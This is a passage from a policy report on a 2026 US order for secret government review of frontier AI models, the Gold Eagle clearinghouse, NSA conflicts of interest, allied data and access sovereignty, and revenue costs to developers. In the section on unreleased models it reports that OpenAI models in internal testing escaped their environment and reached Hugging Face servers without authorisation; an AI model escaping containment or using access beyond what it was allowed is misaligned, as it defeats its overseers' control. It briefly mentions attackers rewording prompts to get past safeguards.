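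Shortening the review to 30 days addressed the worry that it would be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than the gap between two major models. But the shorter review did little to address Sacks's fear that it would become compulsory, which is now the main complaint of the order's critics.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

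The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said that it was already taking in reports. Gold Eagle is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm the findings, rank them by urgency and help distribute the patches. Without such coordination, two banks and a software company might all use AI to scan the same open-source library and send its maintainer three reports of the same bug, while another library goes unscanned.

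CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that outsiders submit findings through a platform that officials developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The government will also use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the programme coordinates companies but does not order them to fix anything, and that officials had not explained how they would protect the data.

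An unpatched flaw is most dangerous when many people can look it up, so a central list of such flaws would be a valuable target. The shortage of people to write and check patches, which Project Glasswing had already exposed, also limits the list's benefit. Ranking the reports helps maintainers decide what to do first but doesn't give them more time to do it. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts largely agreed. They thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with setting priorities.

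Companies also need a reason to hand over what they find. A 2015 law shields them from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without that protection. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that in August the Senate voted to extend it to 11 December, but the House passed a spending bill without an extension.

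### GPT-5.6 as the test case

OpenAI went through a review before a framework for reviews existed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quoted a memo in which Altman told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

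The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected a limit of around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the limits as the best route to a broad release.

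On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, and the model became publicly available the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

The month of previews and the 13 days of limited release add up to about six weeks. That doesn't breach the order's 30-day limit, which covers only the time before partners get a model and so doesn't cap the total delay before general release. De Mooy notes that the case left open when the period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. It is also unclear what the delay achieved, because without a published standard outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's changes made GPT-5.6 safer or only made officials more comfortable with it.

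### Seven secret pages

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. An official pressed by reporters conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Some of the framework's contents leaked after officials went through the text with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices carry out the review, so no single agency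 is responsible for the result.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry in the industry that firms that were not there may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

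Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The government first produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in a post titled *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), described them as revealing the framework "very partly". Later that month the two sides agreed to narrow the request to the framework, its legal basis, the list of trusted partners and the terms of Gold Eagle.

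On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite the September agreement. It did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the entries:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. One of the grounds for withholding it is the exemption for classified national security information, which is odd given what the official had said in August. The government may have classified it since, or may think that it gives away too much about the secret test.
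- On legal authority, the government points only to a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump had declined to sign the earlier version.
- Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release. Officials drew up these lists from confidential customer lists that the government had received.

The emails run from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest probably concern GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, but the last were sent two weeks after the public release of GPT-6 Astra. Officials were therefore probably still clearing partners for another model, which they have not named. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

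Officials have a fair reason to hide the details of the test, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold and an adversary could learn what the NSA worries about. That does not explain why they also hide the time limits, the criteria for choosing partners or the number of models reviewed. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments shortly after Trump signed the order. But CAISI later published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the public may now learn more from the U.S. government about new Chinese models than about new American ones.

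### What a developer risks by declining

Critics on the left and the right call the arrangement a licensing system. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the measures amount to licensing together, though not individually, because the administration now sets the standard for a model and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the request to OpenAI answered a question the June export controls had left open, whether officials had singled out Anthropic or were making policy for the whole industry.

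*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the most practical complaint. Its author had predicted an involuntary licence when Trump signed the order. By 26 June the author's main objection was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get one. A framework has since been written, but if the leaks are accurate, its key terms are still undefined.

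The administration says that participation is voluntary and that the framework balances American leadership in AI against the risk to critical infrastructure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). *Expert Insights*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, presents the order as a more orderly version of what developers already did. OpenAI was already giving vetted defenders early access through its own programme, and a common procedure lets the government learn about new AI abilities in time to protect itself. Just Security adds that Trump could not have imposed a mandatory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

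That is the legal position, but a company deciding whether to take part also has to consider what officials might do next. A developer that sells a covered model without telling the federal government breaks no rule and owes no fine. Commerce could then send it an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic, as Kessler strongly implied to Congress in July.

The developer might well win in court, but it would lose customers while it waited. Taking part takes up to 30 days, plus however long the partner stage lasts. For most companies, taking part is the easy choice. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on firms that want to be in the government's "good graces".

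| | Ordinary licence | Review under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to apply | Everyone the law names | Nobody, formally |
| Standard to meet | Usually published | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
| Time limit | Often set by law | 30 days before partners get access, none after that |
| Penalty for going ahead without approval | Fines or prosecution | None in the order, but a possible export-control letter |
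| Appeal | To the agency or a court | None in the order |
| What approval gives | A right to sell on stated conditions | No legal protection |

The last row matters most to a developer. Government testing before launch did not keep Fable 5 on the market, so a company can complete the whole review and still face the sanction it took part to avoid. Transformer called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the product.

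OpenAI benefited from cooperating, because its customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6 when its public release was delayed by 13 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for a similar period, almost three weeks, but Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using.

The comparison with a licence fits only a few companies. Sources told Axios that many firms with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework, and developers of open models have nothing to submit. No developer has publicly refused a review, so the threat rests on what officials did to Anthropic and what Kessler said afterwards. A later administration could let the threat lapse without amending the order.

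Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that Trump can do it in secret and without a court's approval. He imagines officials clearing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that anyone has done this, but the public could not find out if someone did as long as the partner lists stay secret. That is a good reason to publish the lists, even if every choice so far has been sensible. Several bills in Congress would replace the present arrangement with a statute.

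### The NSA's two jobs

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The agency protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it wants flaws in them repaired, but it also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, and unrepaired flaws can help it do that. A model that finds hundreds of flaws in a month is valuable for both jobs.

The government has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its rules in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat informs other agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, and each says whether it has an interest in the flaw. Officials weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or police work against how widely people use the product, how much damage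 an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the agencies cannot agree, an interagency board votes. The rules favour telling the maker unless there is an overriding reason not to, and officials reconsider each year whether to keep a flaw secret.

AI should tip more of these decisions towards disclosure. Say the NSA tests a new model and it finds a hole in a common brand of router. A month later the trusted partners get the same model, and later the public does. Any of them may find the same hole, so the NSA would have it to itself for only a few weeks. The counterargument is that the flaw is worth most to a spy during those weeks, and an agency might use it first and submit it later. Agencies that discuss flaws case by case could also handle the number that human researchers found, but probably not the number found by a model that scans a billion lines of code.

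Trump's order requires the government to accept conditions on confidentiality and use when it receives a model. A developer could therefore insist that the NSA only evaluate its model and not use it to hunt for flaws to exploit. Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework contains such a condition. Confidentiality conditions could even keep the government from disclosing flaws it finds, because the 2017 rules recognise that agreements with private companies can restrict disclosure.

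Any limit on espionage would have to cover more than the 30 days of review. The NSA had Mythos Preview by April, two months before the order, and it can go on using a model long after a review ends. The NSA is also one of the few agencies that can judge how dangerous a hacking tool is, so the review would lose expertise without it. A safeguard that keeps this expertise would be to let a civilian body such as CAISI hold the model and record what every agency does with it.

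The conflict also affects Gold Eagle, which the Treasury had to set up in consultation with the NSA. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. A company has a reason to withhold its reports if it suspects they might help an intelligence agency break into its customers' systems.

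### Models that nobody has released

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved, and a review of finished products would not have prevented the incident.

The order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but at the August meeting officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for judging a product, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. However, the government then first sees a model after the company's own staff and software agents may have been using it for weeks or months.

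OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's silence and argues that researchers working on the problem cannot know whether the federal review tests for it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute is similarly concerned that companies could be building harmful capabilities, and governments already using them, before the public knows they exist.

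To catch this kind of failure, officials would have to check how a developer isolates and monitors its models during testing, including models it never intends to sell. They would need access to the developer's internal systems for much longer than 30 days, and the developer would have far more reason to refuse.

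## What do allies lose when Washington controls access?

A foreign organisation that uses a closed American model runs two risks. People in the United States may be able to read what it sends (data sovereignty), and the U.S. government may be able to cut off its access (access sovereignty), as happened in June 2026. Encryption, contracts and European servers can considerably reduce the risk of being read, but they do almost nothing to prevent a cutoff.

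A state at the hub of a network can watch the traffic passing through it or shut others out. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described both risks in 2019, using financial messaging and the internet as examples. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) extend the idea to AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that deliver them.

### Where a power company's code goes

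Suppose a German electricity company is one of Anthropic's approved partners. It uses Claude Mythos 5 through Amazon's cloud, on servers in Frankfurt, to check the software that runs its substations. The company sends in its source code and gets back a list of flaws, some with a working exploit as proof.

The list of flaws is more dangerous than the code, because a thief who has only the code still has to find the flaws. Some of them may also stay unfixed for months, because an electricity company has to test each fix before installing it on a running grid.

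Until June, a business with strict privacy needs could arrange "zero data retention", under which Anthropic did not store its prompts or the model's answers. The 30-day storage rule ended this option for Mythos-class models on every platform on 9 June. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a prompt until it gets past the safeguards. For customers of Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the stored data stays with Amazon or Google.

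By default, nobody at Anthropic can read this data, but a few approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Anthropic can also keep data for longer than 30 days if its systems have flagged the data or the law requires keeping it. The exception for flagged data matters more to the electricity company than to most customers, because a request to prove that a substation controller can be hacked looks much like an attack on one.

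Some customers have legal duties that make such storage difficult. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company offers eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention, but only for the Fable models. It also describes a longer-term option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. They can also manage their own encryption keys and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tested a rival system that looks for misuse and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts behind it.

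| How the electricity company runs a model | Where the stored data sits | Could an American provider have to hand it over? | Could Washington stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, direct from Anthropic | With Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model, through Amazon or Google | In that company's cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model, with storage the customer controls | In the customer's cloud account | Depends on who runs the cloud and holds the keys | Yes |
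| Fable model, with zero retention | Nowhere, once the request is finished | Little is left to hand over | Yes |
| Open-weight model, on its own servers | With the electricity company | No | No, once it has the weights |

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who bought access through the big cloud platforms lost the models in June at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

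### What American law can reach

Storing the data in Frankfurt makes it subject to European law but does not exempt it from American law. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give U.S. investigators emails that it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. When a provider under U.S. jurisdiction receives a valid warrant or other legal order, the act requires it to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control," wherever the data is stored.

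In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the U.S. government without France's consent. Under oath, he said that he could not, but added that it had never happened. No American provider can promise to disobey an American court, but under the CLOUD Act officials need a legal order, normally in a criminal investigation, to obtain foreign files.

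U.S. and EU law can also impose contradictory duties on a cloud provider. The EU's Data Act requires providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with European law. Source code and lists of software flaws are mostly non-personal. The CLOUD Act lets a provider use a special procedure to contest a U.S. order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have agreements, and the EU has been negotiating one since 2019. To contest an order for a German customer's data, Amazon would have to argue more generally that U.S. courts should respect other countries' laws.

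American prosecutors have little reason to want a German company's list of software flaws, unless a criminal has been using the company's account. Intelligence agencies have separate powers and a stronger reason to want the list, since an unpatched flaw in a foreign power grid can be useful to the NSA. There is no public evidence that anyone has used stored AI prompts to find such flaws, but a careful company would still want to hold its own encryption keys. Those keys protect only stored data, because the model has to process the code unencrypted.

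Anthropic has also promised to promptly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to the U.S. government. The promise concerns attackers, but a report could still identify a defender whose work resembled an attack.

Anthropic shut off everyone in June partly because it could not check users' nationality. Such checks would not have helped the electricity company, because the order covered all foreigners. A future order might exempt Germans but exclude Chinese and Russian citizens, and checks could then keep the company connected. The export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the company would have to collect identity documents from its engineers and probably share the results with an American provider. The provider would then hold a register of the people who know a power grid's weaknesses, with their nationalities. The CLOUD Act would cover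 that register too, so the company would give up some data sovereignty to gain some access sovereignty.

### How allied governments responded

Europeans had seen a smaller case in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected far more people, and the United States had not accused any of them of anything.

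French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. On 15 June, three days after the cut-off, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, published proposals for greater European autonomy in *Dependence Day?* (2026), which said the kill switch was no longer hypothetical. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's own AI capability the central question for its defence. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected these and similar reactions from politicians across Europe, most of whom wanted Europe to build more of its own AI.

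Most of the money and plans behind this predate the cut-off. Britain had committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and in April it launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI firms. Its hardware plan, published in June, includes a £750 million national supercomputer. British firms are building an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. In 2024, Canada set aside up to C$2 billion for domestic AI computing. France and Germany are setting up a joint research effort with the European Commission on advanced models.

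Nolan reports that the Netherlands, like France and Germany, had begun to replace Microsoft in public-sector systems before June. It also has something to bargain with, because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines used to make advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies use such strengths to negotiate for access. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue that Europe has no such leverage, because any obvious retaliation would hurt Europe itself. They are right that withholding Dutch chipmaking machines would harm Europe's own supply of chips. But a government can bargain with something it would rather not withhold, as Washington does with its models.

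Britain's most useful asset may be its AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview in April, the month Anthropic announced it. The institute gives developers expert testing in return for early access, and the government learns what upcoming models can do. The institute could not prevent the models from being switched off in June, but it put Britain five months ahead of the EU.

### The EU's five-month wait for Mythos

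ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos until September, after waiting almost two months for an offer. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to be given access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would "ensure" access, if needed, once its powers under the EU's AI Act took effect in August.

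Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU had to set up security safeguards before access could begin, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. In early June, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the terms were still open, and the export controls came about a week later.

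Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Washington caused only part of the delay. Anthropic had also been slow to offer the model, and the EU was not ready to receive it securely. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, though the agency's existing access to earlier OpenAI models helped.

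Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5.1 when ENISA finally got access to Mythos, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the agency could not use the new version. The Next Web is more cautious, saying nobody has disclosed exactly which configuration ENISA received.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models to evaluate them, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or order a model off the European market. These powers help a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, but they do little to help an electricity company that wants to use one. Ordering a model off the market would leave the company without it, just as Washington's order did.

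The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, gives the Commission and ENISA until the end of 2026 to write a "blueprint" setting out which European organisations should get restricted models, under what security conditions, and what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws one. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. The blueprint is only guidance and puts no new obligations on developers, but it could save time. Much of ENISA's wait was spent deciding how to hold the model safely, and the next European body could start from an agreed answer.

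Sevenard and Cook read the planning for a withdrawal of access as an implicit admission that Europe is dependent. They are right, but the admission is unremarkable, since a hospital that buys a backup generator also admits that it depends on the power company. Their better point is that a plan for losing a model cannot replace having another one to use.

### How the EU grades a cloud service

Vendors can use "sovereign" to mean many things. In October 2025 the European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, a grading scheme with five levels. It first used the scheme in a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services.

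| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sovereignty | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law |
| 1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and companies outside the EU still have exclusive control |
| 2 | Data sovereignty | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| 3 | Digital resilience | EU law is enforceable, and foreign companies have only marginal control |
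| 4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU has complete control, only EU law applies, and there are no critical foreign dependencies |

A service gets a separate level for each of eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law, control of data and AI, day-to-day operation and the supply chain. Bidders must reach a minimum level on every objective. The Commission then compares the remaining bids using a weighted score, in which the supply chain counts for 20% and exposure to foreign law for 10%. Without the minimum levels, a good average could hide a serious weakness, such as a service with excellent security whose data a foreign court can order the provider to hand over.

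The electricity company's set-up in Frankfurt might reach level 1 or 2 for data if the company held its own keys. It would hardly get past level 1 for control of the technology, because only Anthropic has the weights and it can withdraw the model. A service can reach level 2, called "data sovereignty", and still depend on a foreign supplier whose government can order it to stop. A buyer worried about a repeat of what happened in June should look for at least level 3.

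On 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only around 10% of public-sector cloud contracts. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the wider package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. The package is also meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but the Commission has not settled how to finance it.

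### Why most countries cannot train a rival

A country could avoid both risks by training its own leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, conclude that almost no country can do this except the United States and China, which control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and on that trend a training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size at the leading developers, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. Even with the money, an ally could not quickly hire the research staff or acquire what the leading laboratories have learned from earlier models.

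Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, which helps the leaders as much as those who are behind. If a country spends the same amount on training every year, better algorithms make its budget go about 2.8 times as far after twelve months. The leaders get the same gain and also multiply their spending by 3.5 each year, so their effective computing grows about tenfold. They match the country's yearly progress in five and a half months. The country therefore falls about another half-year behind every year, even if its researchers are just as good.

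National programmes are not free of American control either. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in one survey have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has its own family of open-weight models. But it still relies on American chips, and it has accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

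The Commission is more ambitious and wants Europe to develop its own frontier models. It expects this to take hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private, but argues that not building them may cost even more. Europe has a far better chance of succeeding than a small country acting alone. But the electricity company needs something it can use next year, and Woodward and Rogoyski's proposals are more practical for that.

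### Layers of protection

The paper proposes several layers of protection, each covering a different way of losing access. Governments would first negotiate guarantees like those they already have for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access stops. This layer costs the least but is also the least reliable, as the paper's example of GPS shows. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe did not find any promise of access credible enough and built its own satellite system, Galileo. A promise about AI would also have to hold through the next security scare.

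A national or regional set of computers for running models, rather than training them, would do the most for access sovereignty. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Government departments and critical industries could run licensed or open-weight models there without anyone abroad being able to read their data. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, because a foreign government can close a download site as easily as it can close a service. A country also needs the hardware to use those weights, since the largest open-weight models need dozens of specialised chips to run. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which brings other risks.

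Small countries could pool their money for this, as EU members already do for supercomputers. Companies would use at least two independent suppliers, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practise switching to it. While the better American model was unavailable, the electricity company could use the reserve model to sort alarms and review routine code, though the weaker model would miss some flaws.

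Woodward and Rogoyski also want countries to keep and train people who can test and operate these models, and to spend on basic security first. They think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from a pound spent on patching and monitoring than from a pound spent on training a model. Most successful intrusions still rely on neglected updates, weak passwords and exposed systems, which a company can fix without AI.

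They answer three objections. One is that allies need not worry about dependence because controls on models will fail anyway, as those on encryption did. They reply that controls fail slowly, and that a country is worse off if it is locked out for months while models improve rapidly. This is convincing if freely available models stay far behind the restricted ones, and much less so if they catch up within weeks.

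Another possibility is that the models' hacking abilities will level off, making an older model good enough for defence. In August they thought it would be imprudent to plan on this, and they were right. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken through AISI's tougher simulated network in every completed run.

It is reasonable for allies to plan for a second cut-off, even though June may have been an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from a single case, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. Lutnick has reserved the right to do so, and the U.S. government now helps choose the early users of new models through its voluntary review.

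### How much harm the cut-off did

The immediate damage in June was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so British hospitals can hardly have come to depend on it, though one member of Parliament described them as suddenly stripped of it. Anthropic's older models kept working, and Fable 5 came back in under three weeks. Some businesses had to stop mid-task. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, and that delay could have mattered more because they were using it to find flaws in critical systems. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the security risk prospective rather than immediate.

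The same order would do more harm now that customers have had months to build Mythos-class models into their work. Washington could also restore access selectively, as it did on 26 June, and ask for something in return, such as less cooperation with Chinese firms. An ally with no alternative would find it hard to refuse.

Many European companies still don't want to buy European technology. Christian Klein, who runs the German software company SAP, argued in 2025 against building European data centres to compete with the large American cloud companies. SAP has a stake in the question because it sells software that runs on those companies' clouds, but security teams also have a practical reason to prefer American models. If a European model misses a flaw that Mythos would have found, the company using it has more sovereignty but its network remains vulnerable. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University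 doubts that an all-out race is worth the cost if European models are only a few percentage points behind, and favours smaller, more efficient ones. That seems right for most office work, but the gap was much larger for writing and testing exploits. In July the best open-weight model took full control in none of 41 test cases, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

Allies also benefit from American restrictions. A control that keeps a dangerous model from criminals protects a hospital in Lyon as much as one in Ohio. That benefit shrinks when the control also takes the model away from the people defending the hospital, as it did in June.

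Allies' loss of access can also make the United States less secure. Peter Swire made this point about banks, which are connected across borders, and it also applies to suppliers. An American carmaker that buys parts and software from a German firm has connected that firm to its network. If the German firm is poorly defended, an attacker can use that connection to reach the carmaker.

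## What do restrictions cost American developers?

The costs that anyone can estimate look small. The June withdrawal probably cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars in sales at most, in a quarter when it took in $11.6 billion, and the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 probably cost OpenAI less than $400 million. A lasting loss of customers' confidence would cost far more, but there is little sign of one in the revenue figures so far. Chinese models have been gaining ground in the United States since before June, mostly because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

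### Lost and delayed sales

Anthropic grew so fast in 2026 that an interruption of almost three weeks is hard to find in its accounts. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives revenue figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% |

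The withdrawal could have contributed to the slowdown after June only through after-effects, such as customers who left for good. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so nearly all the lost sales fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other explanations. Users disliked several recent Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some people say demand dips in the summer. He also mentions Fable's data retention, a safeguard against misuse that Anthropic imposed on its customers before the government stepped in.

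A rough calculation suggests that the withdrawal of Fable 5 cost Anthropic little revenue. In late May the company's revenue was $47 billion a year, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). That is about $2.4 billion over the 19 days that Fable was unavailable, but most of it came from models that stayed on sale. Willison also quotes a breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models by companies that use Ramp's corporate credit cards. Fable ranked third, after Opus 4.8 (28.0%) and Sonnet 4.6 (8.3%). If Fable would have brought in 8% of the $2.4 billion, Anthropic lost about $200 million in Fable sales. Many customers presumably switched to Opus, which costs half as much per token, so the net loss may have been closer to $100 million. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but even if Fable's real share was twice as high, the lost sales would be less than 4% of the quarter's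 revenue.

Anthropic's revenue growth around the shutdown supports the same conclusion. Its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). That was 38% higher than about two months earlier, before the shutdown.

The order gave investors concerns beyond three weeks of lost sales. Four days after it was issued, Fortune (2026) asked whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for the risk that the government could switch off its flagship product overnight. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before and after the order. The forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the estimated chance of a public share sale by then fell from about 88% to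 78%, and the low end of the range for the company's value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The forecasts recovered about half to three-quarters of these declines once Commerce lifted the controls.

These are one forecaster's judgements, but later events fit them. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that this price was higher than originally planned and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Buyers paid it knowing what had happened in June. The prospectus also warns that government actions could reduce Anthropic's revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely include such warnings, but few have already had officials force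 a flagship product off the market.

OpenAI lost revenue because it sold GPT-5.6 later than it wanted to. A press report that Willison quotes put the company's annualised revenue at over $40 billion, up 35% since the start of the quarter, and attributed the growth to the July launch of GPT-5.6. The increase is about $10.4 billion a year. If GPT-5.6 caused all of it and the limited release delayed it by 13 days, OpenAI lost about $370 million. The true figure is probably lower, because other products also contributed and OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch somewhat anyway.

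### Costs outside the revenue figures

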